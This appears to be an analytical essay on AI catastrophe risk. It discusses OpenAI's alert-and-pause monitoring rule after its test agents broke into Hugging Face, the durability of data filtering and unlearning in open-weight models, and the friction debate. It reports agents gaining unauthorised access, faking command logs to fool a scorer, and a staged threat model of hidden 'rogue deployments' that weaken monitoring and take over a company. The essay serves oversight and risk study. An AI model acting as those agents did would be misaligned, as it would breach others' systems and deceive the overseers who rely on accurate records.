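OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read models' reasoning and actions during training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

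Under the new rule, a test continues only if somebody can show that the alert is false, so staff who are unsure must pause it. On 27 June, a test continued unless somebody saw a need to stop it. The American aviation regulator took that earlier approach after the second 737 MAX crash, while the Chinese and European regulators took the stricter one. On 19 July, even if the alert had taken 30 minutes to reach anyone, the new rule would have required a pause by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

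False alarms are the main threat to such a rule. If a monitor had caught all six of Anthropic's harmful runs and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, staff would have received about 147 alerts, of which 4% were real. Checking each for half an hour would take 74 hours, which a large company could easily spare. The greater danger is that staff who see 24 false alarms for each real one start to dismiss alerts without looking.

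The rule also covers only alerts that page somebody. In May, employees on one team noticed the problem, but the information did not go beyond that team. OpenAI is planning a separate procedure for passing on what employees notice, which would address that failure more directly.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack in detail and improving its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, and a monitor should do well on the case its designers learned from. A better test would use incidents the designers had never seen and measure how often the monitor raised false alarms. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because the company's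 safeguards were outside the scope of their investigation.

This kind of monitoring also relies on accurate records. Some agents worked on ways to fake the record of the commands they had run, to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the records of at least 96 agents, about 7% of those they studied. All the alterations were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors read. The agents showed little sign of trying to hide their reasoning, but a later model might try to.

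A day's notice would have been less than OpenAI already had, since it received warnings 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in. If the new monitor had paged the same staff under the old rules, they might again have decided that the test could continue. The duty to pause matters more than the new monitor, because a day is ample time for a response that should take an hour.

### An ordinary lapse or something new

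Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* finds the failure ordinary, despite the drama. OpenAI gave capable software plenty of time, fewer safeguards than usual and a route to the outside that the company had overlooked. Hugging Face had weaknesses too. noze points to an internal account that a setup error had given administrator rights over several clusters, much like PocketOS's token, whose permissions were also too broad. On this reading, the remedies are familiar ones, such as narrower permissions, separate networks and faster alerts.

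The escape has a precedent in the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that got out of the lab. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the two incidents differ. One difference is that the worm's author had written its method of attack in advance, whereas OpenAI's agents found both the target and the method without staff specifying either.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation. The agents' cooperation supports this description. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents divided up the work and took assignments from one another, and that some risked failing their own task to obtain information for the rest. The investigators believe no single agent of similar ability could have achieved the same results, however long it ran.

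Speed also makes ordinary weaknesses more dangerous. Most of the agents' actions failed, according to Forlini, but if only one in a thousand had opened a new way forward, 17,600 actions would still have opened about 18. A person trying something once a minute for eight hours a day would need 37 days to make as many attempts, which would give defenders more chances to notice. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's similar conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

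The ordinary reading better explains why nobody stopped the agents, since a rule to pause and a clear chain of command would probably have been enough at any point from 27 June onwards. The other better explains why the repair of 6 July lasted less than two days. Engineers usually assume that a repaired fault stays fixed, but these agents kept searching until they found another. Neither reading shows how often this will happen. Dubach warns that one unusual test with reduced safeguards is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and OpenAI found that its standard instructions and controls for released products could cut such behaviour more than a hundredfold.

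### What the companies could undo

Both companies could repair their systems. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected machines. The agents had left test code around its network that closely resembled hidden attack tools. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the responders rebuilt any system they were unsure about. A co-author of a post-mortem on the attack, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, recommends rebuilding over trying to trace the attacker's path, because an AI model helping to trace it may invent part of it.

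The agents could have done lasting damage by altering software that other people download from Hugging Face. They had obtained permission to change some of its code, but the company found no unauthorised change in anything it had published.

OpenAI had to rebuild one of its own clusters and remove the model from use. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. They later found another copy, which was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Although OpenAI controlled the computers and wanted the model off, it took nine days after recognising the problem to stop the last known copy.

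No company could undo the copying, because stolen code or data stays readable wherever a copy survives, unlike a stolen password, which becomes useless when its owner changes it. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and a private 731-megabyte file. By Hugging Face's account, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with cybersecurity tests.

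OpenAI can delete the copies on its own servers. But the agents had also posted some private data, part of it encrypted, to public pages, and a stranger could have downloaded it before anyone took it down. Hugging Face found no sign of bulk extraction from its internal database, though Dubach points out that this doesn't mean no data was taken. The harm appears to have been modest because the agents were looking for material about a test. If they had posted medical records the same way, the patients could not have made those records private again.

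## Releasing model weights and other AI harms that cannot be undone

OpenAI's agents copied private data from Hugging Face, and neither company could be sure of deleting every copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up similar control. Anyone can download this "open-weight" model, run it on their own computers, change it and pass it on. If it later proves dangerous, the developer can't recall it.

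A company that keeps its model on its own servers can change or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release. The developer of an open-weight model also can't see how people use it, so it may be slow to learn of a problem. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the weights, and if the developer publishes a corrected version, the old copies still work.

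Publishing the weights is therefore a choice that the developer cannot undo. Strangers start to download the file soon after the upload, and the developer can no longer stop the release once they do, so most of the useful safety work has to happen before then.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried to make a model less dangerous before publishing it. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps on 23 October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training, so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

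| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who switched from K3 to K3.1 Pro gained 47.7 points on this test, and reversing the cuts would add another 9.5. K3 was already capable. NIST, the US standards agency, found it better at developing such attacks than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model in that field as of June.

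The timing of the cuts may explain why they did so little. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added, so the cuts presumably affected only the added training. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, since repairing software requires much of the knowledge needed to attack it. Moonshot was trying to improve that skill, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents.

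DeepSeek's model was already available and scored higher, so the release added less danger than the jump from 33% to 81% suggests. But Moonshot's figures are for the model as released, before anyone else had retrained it. The best evidence on what retraining can restore comes from smaller research models.

### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on data of their choice. A developer that wants to keep some dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model therefore needs a method that still works after such training.

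Unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, but retraining can usually restore it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none could stop a model from relearning what it had lost. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that nobody can yet certify that such a method has removed knowledge rather than hidden it. Hidden knowledge may return after a little retraining.

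Filtering the training data works better than adding safeguards afterwards, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text on sensitive biology topics from the training data of some. They tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using fairly harmless questions. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects and resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found filtering up to ten times more durable than unlearning in models with 1.8 billion parameters.

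Even so, the protection is modest in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run 100 steps of retraining could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Their 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the tokens used in each model's original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing this filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable data. Getting that data may be harder. The harmless stand-in datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous data to be harder to assemble.

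Maiwald and colleagues also filtered the training data of models that analyse proteins. This weakened the models' performance on viral proteins, but retraining restored it for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so much larger models might be better protected. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, arguing that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* may be an artefact.

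Knowledge may be harder to restore if developers suppress it during training as well as filtering it out of the data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical text and then, at regular intervals, trained the model to get worse at predicting a sample of it. Their largest model, with about one billion parameters, needed over 20 times as much retraining to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method seems to improve with scale. But retraining on about two million tokens, or 0.01% of the original training, was still enough to catch up on the main measure.

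Filtering also can't prevent a model from using information that the user supplies, as O'Brien and colleagues found. This limitation is less serious because somebody who can find the information could often use it without the model.

All these methods make misuse slower or more expensive, but no one has shown that any of them lasts. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's view that such safeguards are promising but hard to make robust. It also describes more radical ideas. A developer could confine a dangerous ability to one part of the model and leave that part out of the release, or encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with authorisation. Encryption could make a release partly reversible, because the key holder could refuse to authorise further use, but it would also take away much of the independence that makes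 people want open weights. Researchers have not yet demonstrated either idea on a leading model.

### The value of waiting

A developer that can't reverse a release has a reason to learn more beforehand. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice about land, which an owner could develop now or later but could never return to wilderness. They showed that waiting has an extra value if the owner expects to learn more, because the owner can still act on the new information. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. This extra value is the quasi-option value mentioned earlier, and it exists even for an owner who cares only about the average outcome.

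Suppose publishing a model's weights earns 10 units in each of two periods. With probability 0.1, the model proves dangerous in the second period, when it earns nothing and causes a loss of 150 units. A developer that waits finds out whether the model is dangerous before deciding whether to publish.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6 | 4 |
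| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Release in a form the developer can withdraw in time | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 19 |

Waiting is better than publishing now only because the developer learns something. If it learned nothing, it would face the same gamble at the start of the second period, with an average result of −6. It would then not publish and would end up with 0, less than the 4 it could have had by publishing at once. The information raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9, so the quasi-option value is 9.

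Now let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Publishing now is worth

10 + 10(1 − p) − 150p = 20 − 160p

and waiting is worth

10(1 − p) = 10 − 10p

By waiting, the developer gives up the 10 it would have earned in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 150p. The two amounts are equal when 150p = 10, so p = 1/15, or about 0.067.

Publishing now is better than never publishing if p is below 0.125. If p is between 0.067 and 0.125, a developer that considers only those two choices will publish, although waiting would be better. The larger the possible loss, the lower the threshold for waiting. If the loss were 15,000 instead of 150, waiting would be better whenever the chance of danger was above one in 1,500. People who agree about how likely a model is to be dangerous can therefore disagree about releasing it because they have different worst cases in mind.

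Real tests are imperfect. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.1 and a test detects a dangerous model with probability s, but never condemns a safe one. A developer that waits and publishes whatever passes can expect

9 − 15(1 − s)

which is more than 4 only if s is above two-thirds. A less sensitive test would not justify the delay.

Tests of an open-weight model also have to cover what other people might turn it into. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. Running such a test before an irreversible decision is sensible, but it shows only what OpenAI could do with the weights in 2025, and attackers can keep using them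 as retraining methods improve.

A developer can also learn by hosting the model first and publishing the weights later. Suppose hosting earns only 5 in the first period, because some users need the weights. If hosting reveals any danger before the weights are published, the total is 5 + 9 = 14, compared with 9 for keeping the model private while testing it. Moonshot hosted K3.1 Pro for up to 12 days before publishing the weights, but at launch it had promised to release them by 4 November. A fixed date leaves little quasi-option value unless the company is willing to miss it.

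### What makes a harm permanent

Developers cannot take back model weights once they have published them, though the harm that follows may be reversible. AI harms can be permanent for different reasons, and the reason affects what people can do afterwards.

| Harm | Why it lasts | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Nobody can restore a life | Prevent more deaths and support survivors |
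| Spread of dangerous knowledge or stolen weights | Copies are cheap and hard to find | Restrict the materials or computers needed to use them, and build defences |
| A self-sustaining process, such as a pathogen | It spreads without further help from its maker | Slow it, protect people from it and sometimes eradicate it |
| Loss of the skills or institutions needed to correct errors | People need them to carry out the repair | Rebuild from records and the experts who remain |
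| A lasting seizure of power | The rulers control the means of removing them | Resist, exploit divisions among the rulers and seek outside help |
| Extinction | Nobody is left | Nothing |

Dangerous knowledge can become harmless even if nobody can erase it. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw, for example, are useless once everyone has patched it. In October 2026 a wave of serious flaws became public, and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert also thought that more people and money were going into repairs, and took reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. Vaccines, however, take time to develop and have to reach billions of people, so published knowledge about a pathogen could stay dangerous for much longer than knowledge about a software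 flaw.

The size of a model can also limit who uses it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up about 3,000 gigabytes, or the memory of nearly 40 processors with 80 gigabytes apiece. Few people own that much equipment, so a government could ask the companies that rent it out to refuse to run a particular model. This would not stop a state or a large criminal group, and it would work less well as hardware improved or as people made smaller models with similar abilities. If the weights were stolen and the thief has kept them secret, the police might also find every copy, which is hopeless once a model is public.

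Unlike a stolen file, a pathogen can do harm without anyone choosing to use it, so arresting its maker doesn't stop it. But self-sustaining processes can sometimes be stopped. Smallpox spread for many centuries, and killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. An AI model that copied itself from device to device might be similar, since people could eventually remove it but could not undo the harm it had already done.

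The loss of skills is easy to overlook because it may cause no damage by itself. In the 2000s, the US government found that it no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish a nuclear warhead. It had kept few records, and nearly all the people who had made the material in the 1980s had left. It relearned the process, but only after a long delay and at considerable expense. If people left a task to AI for a generation, they might also forget how to do it, and they would have to relearn it during the emergency when the AI failed. Losing courts, regulators or a free press is worse in one respect, because people rely on them to discover that something has gone wrong.

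Dictatorships have often ended because a ruler died, lost a war or lost the support of soldiers and officials. AI could make a seizure of power last longer if it did the work of people who might refuse orders, and an AI system would not grow old. This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed such a regime. Rivals inside the regime could still act against it, and so could foreign governments unless it controlled the whole world.

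People made aircraft and power grids safer partly by investigating accidents, but nobody would be left to investigate human extinction. All the evidence has to come from smaller failures, experiments and theory, which makes it harder to know how likely extinction is and also more important to find out.

### The costs of waiting

Delay can also do permanent harm. If an open-weight model would help researchers find a treatment a year sooner, some patients will die because of the wait. In the example, the developer that waits loses the 10 it could have earned in the first period, and it may lose later benefits too, perhaps because users have moved to a competitor. With a 10% chance of danger, waiting stops being worthwhile if the gain from a safe model in the second period falls from 10 to about 4.4.

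Waiting also achieves less if someone else is about to release a similar model. Suppose four-fifths of the harm would happen anyway, so that one developer's decision accounts for a loss of only 30. Publishing now is then worth 10 + 9 − 3 = 16, compared with 9 for waiting. Moonshot could have reasoned this way about DeepSeek's model. But DeepSeek could reason the same way about its competitors, and if every developer did, they would release dangerous models without delay. An agreement among developers or a law binding all of them could prevent this, though it would have to cover several countries.

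In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. There are many more defenders, they have more computing power, and they can search their own software for flaws before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into most organisations without AI. Saxe wants companies to offer their best hosted models widely while watching for abuse, and also to publish more open-weight models.

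This is a good case for giving defenders access to hosted models, which companies can still withdraw, but a weaker one for publishing weights. Saxe expects attackers to avoid hosted models because companies monitor them, and to prefer open-weight models because they can remove the safeguards. But some defenders need open weights, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack on its systems.

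Restricting the release of weights can also entrench the few companies able to build the best models. O'Brien and colleagues list less concentrated power among the benefits of open weights, along with transparency and research. If only a handful of companies or governments controlled the most capable AI, one of them would find it easier to seize power, and that might be impossible to reverse. So a rule that prevents one kind of irreversible harm can make another more likely. Which risk is greater depends on whether a capable model is more dangerous when everyone has it or when only a few do, and that probably varies by subject. Many people benefit from a model that helps with general programming, but very few have a legitimate use for detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Developers can often remove that knowledge from a model without giving up its programming ability.

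The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that irreversibility comes in degrees. In a sense every decision is irreversible, because nobody can go back in time. Societies also allow driving, even though it causes deaths, which are irreversible. A rule against all irreversible harm would therefore forbid almost everything, including the rule itself if it caused permanent harm. Sunstein thinks people should give up something to keep their options open, and should give up more when the possible loss is more serious or harder to repair. Publishing the weights of a small translation model is as irreversible as publishing those of a model that could help to start a pandemic, but only the second justifies a long delay.

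Money spent on safety may also be impossible to recover. The economist Charles Kolstad studied this problem for climate change in the 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a power company can't get its money back from pollution controls that later prove unnecessary, which is a reason to wait for better information before buying them. Kolstad found that the reason to wait could outweigh the reason to act early. The permanence of emissions affects today's decision only if people might later need to take gases back out of the air because cutting new emissions would not be enough.

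The same reasoning applies to AI, but the conclusion may differ. In the example, waiting is worth 5 more than publishing now, so a developer should spend up to 5 on the tests that make waiting useful, even if it can never recover the money. A few months of testing has a limited cost, and the developer can stop if it finds nothing. A permanent licensing system is harder to abandon, because officials, specialist firms and established companies come to have an interest in keeping it. Kolstad's objection is therefore stronger against permanent rules than against a delay with an end date. But a developer that has published a dangerous model may well wish it could take back every copy.

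## Whether physical and social limits would slow an AI catastrophe

A company that has published a dangerous model can't take it back, but the model does no harm until a person or an AI agent uses it. Causing harm with it usually takes computers, electricity, equipment and other people's help, any of which may be slow to obtain. Such limits, whether physical, legal, economic or social, are called friction. A lot of friction between a capable AI and a catastrophe should give people a long time to respond. But friction can also slow the response, which may leave people no better off.

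### The case for slow change

The best-known argument for slow change comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its large effects on society to take decades. Somebody has to invent a method, build products with it and persuade people to try them, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan gave an example from software, in which a language model is the method, a code editor built on it is the product, and people who make simple apps with the editor are the early adopters. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later stages.

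In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A long chain of decisions separates a new ability from its effects, and people can intervene at many points. Many of the limits on an AI system also lie outside it, so it could not escape them by improving its own design.

Their evidence is mostly that people make little use of the technology they already have. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They also point to a 2021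 essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to predict what AI would be like in 2026. He was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, and has acknowledged this.

These figures are now old, but the argument has held up through a year of rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them.

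In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the argument works much better for the economy than for deliberate attacks. They write that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon. Their case for safety therefore depends on defence. A person planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make all of these harder to get.

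*AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection, that the effects of AI may be gradual only at first. Anything that doubles at a steady rate looks slow early on, so a few years with little effect would not show whether a technology spreads slowly or has only started to spread.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, examined the physical limits in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only the death of every human being, and asked whether an AI could cause this, not whether it would try.

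They worked through three scenarios.

**Nuclear war.** The team considered governments giving AI a role in launch decisions, AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and AI taking control of the weapons. None of these scenarios led to extinction. The world has over 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. Even an attack on the places with the most to burn would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

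**Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. If 5,000 were enough, a disease would have to leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive to prevent recovery. RAND thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. RAND could not say whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

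**Climate manipulation.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move to cooler places, even to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them could make the planet uninhabitable. RAND considered this a true extinction threat that might disprove its hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

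The last scenario gives the longest warning. At ten megatons a year, it would take 30 years to make 300 megatons, and atmospheric monitoring can detect much smaller emissions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2012. At that rate, it would take about 23,000 years to release 300 megatons. But measuring, confirming and publishing the increase took more than five years, and scientists might not be looking for an unfamiliar gas.

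RAND concluded that extinction could not happen by accident in any of the three scenarios. To cause it, an AI would have to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running after its human maintainers had died. The last requirement is a serious obstacle today, because power stations and data centres would soon stop without staff. It matters less if the AI aims to kill most people rather than everyone, because it could kill billions before it shut down.

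The scenarios could also combine. The Sociable quotes RAND's observation that a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where people had survived. A much smaller population would be less likely to survive the next natural disaster.

### Losing control before anyone is extinct

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND measured the wrong thing, because whoever seizes power rarely needs to kill the whole population. In 1940, German bombers destroyed much of Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group argues that an AI could likewise take control first and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

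The Dutch example exaggerates how easy this would be. German bombing killed about 43,000 people in Britain in 1940 and 1941, around 0.09% of the population and seven times the Dutch proportion, and Britain fought on. The Netherlands surrendered when a German army already held much of the country and was threatening to bomb more cities. The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a country will surrender unless we also know what other power the attacker has.

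But the Observatory is right that loss of control is the first point of no return. Most of the obstacles in RAND's study protect people from extinction but would not prevent a loss of control. An AI that ruled over people could have them look after the power stations, so it would not need to run without maintainers. It would not need extinction as a goal either. It would still need control of important systems and enough human cooperation, which it might get by stealing money and hiring people who didn't know whom they were working for.

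The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why a very capable AI would use only those three methods. This is true, but the Observatory doesn't suggest a fourth, and the argument that an AI might think of some other method is hard to weigh against RAND's numbers. RAND's recommendations would help whichever of them is right, because fewer nuclear weapons, tighter control of the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for new diseases would make a catastrophe harder to cause, with or without AI.

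### Slow steps that nobody sees

A long preparation gives people time only if they know about it. If W is the whole response window and h is the time before anyone notices, the time they can use is

W − h

Physical and social limits that slow an AI catastrophe give people more time to respond only if someone notices the preparation. If the preparation takes ten years and nobody notices for nine and a half, six months remain. Building a power station or a chemical plant is slow and hard to hide. Designing a pathogen, collecting passwords and winning an official's trust can also take a long time, but outsiders may see no sign of them.

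People also remove friction themselves when they give AI more tasks and permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be careful about this, and to demand reliable performance in less important work before trusting an AI with consequential decisions. A reader who commented on their essay through Hypothesis, a web annotation tool, objected that a highly capable AI could persuade its way past such a requirement. The AI might not need to persuade anyone, because a good record makes people comfortable giving it more access. That record would be misleading if the AI behaved well only when little was at stake or when somebody was checking.

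In other cases, physical and social limits slow only the start. Making a pathogen takes laboratory equipment, skill and time, but the disease then spreads without any of them. For harms like these, the obstacles before release matter much more than anything that might slow the harm afterwards.

### AI research inside a company

A company can put a new AI model to work internally as soon as its training ends. It doesn't have to design a product, win over customers or wait for a regulator, so most of the friction Narayanan and Kapoor describe is missing. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. That attack is a counterexample to the claim that harm comes only with deployment, unless an internal test counts as deployment.

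*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes how fast an AI catastrophe might unfold without such friction. A fictional company automates its own research and, in about a year, goes from an AI that programs better than any person to one that far exceeds human ability in general. In one of the two endings, officials see evidence that the AI is pursuing its own goals but keep using it because they fear falling behind China. The AI helps build a large robot economy and then, in 2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

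In this story, physical limits still slow the AI, which needs more than two years after it becomes superhuman to build the robots and factories that let it do without people. That delay helps people only if somebody is suspicious enough to use it, and they waste it because they trust the AI and the factories make them richer.

AI Futures Project has since pushed back its forecast for the full automation of programming by a few years, in late 2025, and then partly reversed that change in 2026. A later start would give people more time to prepare, but it would not lengthen the interval between automated research and a superhuman AI, which matters more once things have begun to go wrong. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

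In November 2026 METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

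A simple formula shows how much physical limits could still restrain such research. Let s be the share of research time that AI can't shorten, such as waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. If AI makes all the rest k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

| Share that AI can't shorten | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else instant |
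|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

If s is the share of research time that is limited by chips and that AI can't shorten, research can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/s, however capable the AI becomes. If AI alone had doubled the pace at Anthropic, s could have been no more than half. The doubling would show that chips don't prevent a large acceleration, but not how much further it can go. Researchers might also find ways to run smaller experiments, which would reduce s and raise the limit.

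Kapoor and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They see AI's performance on open-ended tasks falling further behind its performance on tasks with easily checked answers. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks. The disagreement is over how much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks or could be reorganised into them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think even self-improving AI would overcome external limits, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

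Even a doubling in the pace of AI progress makes it harder for lawmakers to keep up, because legislatures have not sped up to match. If AI keeps improving at twice its old pace, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive after what used to be four years' worth of progress.

### A hidden foothold

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators who studied the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, wrote in August 2026 that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra expected that by February 2027 leading agents would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. This is a forecast about what agents will be able to do, not a prediction of a takeover by that date.

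The later steps would take longer:

1. The hidden agents weaken the security and monitoring systems that might find them.
2. They draw newer, more capable models into the group.
3. The company hands more of its work to AI, and the group gradually gains control of the company and of the models it develops.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which makes it possible to seize power by force.

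In this account, almost everything that could slow a catastrophe comes from people, and they remove it voluntarily. The company keeps supplying the computers and delegating the work, and governments keep buying the result. Cotra worries most that people would not know they had a reason to stop, because a later group of agents, unlike the one in July, might try to hide from them.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each link in such a chain needs its own evidence, and the evidence here is much stronger for the first step than for the last. The July incident showed how far agents can get into a company's systems, but nobody has seen agents recruit a more capable successor or keep control of a monitoring system. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concludes that current systems could not make humanity lose control. To do so, they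 would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown. "Halfway" is also hard to interpret without a scale.

How long a foothold could last depends on how often somebody searches for it and how likely each search is to find it. Suppose a company searches every week, and each search has a 5% chance of finding the hidden agents. The chance that they are still undiscovered after n weeks is 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 13 weeks, 26% after half a year and 7% after a year, so even a mediocre search usually succeeds if it is repeated often enough. But the agents have an 81% chance of staying hidden for the first four weeks, and if they then manage to disable the searches, they are safe until somebody looks in a different way. This is a strong reason to keep some of the searches independent of the company's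 own AI systems. The example also assumes that the company searches at all, and Anthropic searched its own test records only after OpenAI's announcement.

### Losing influence without an alarm

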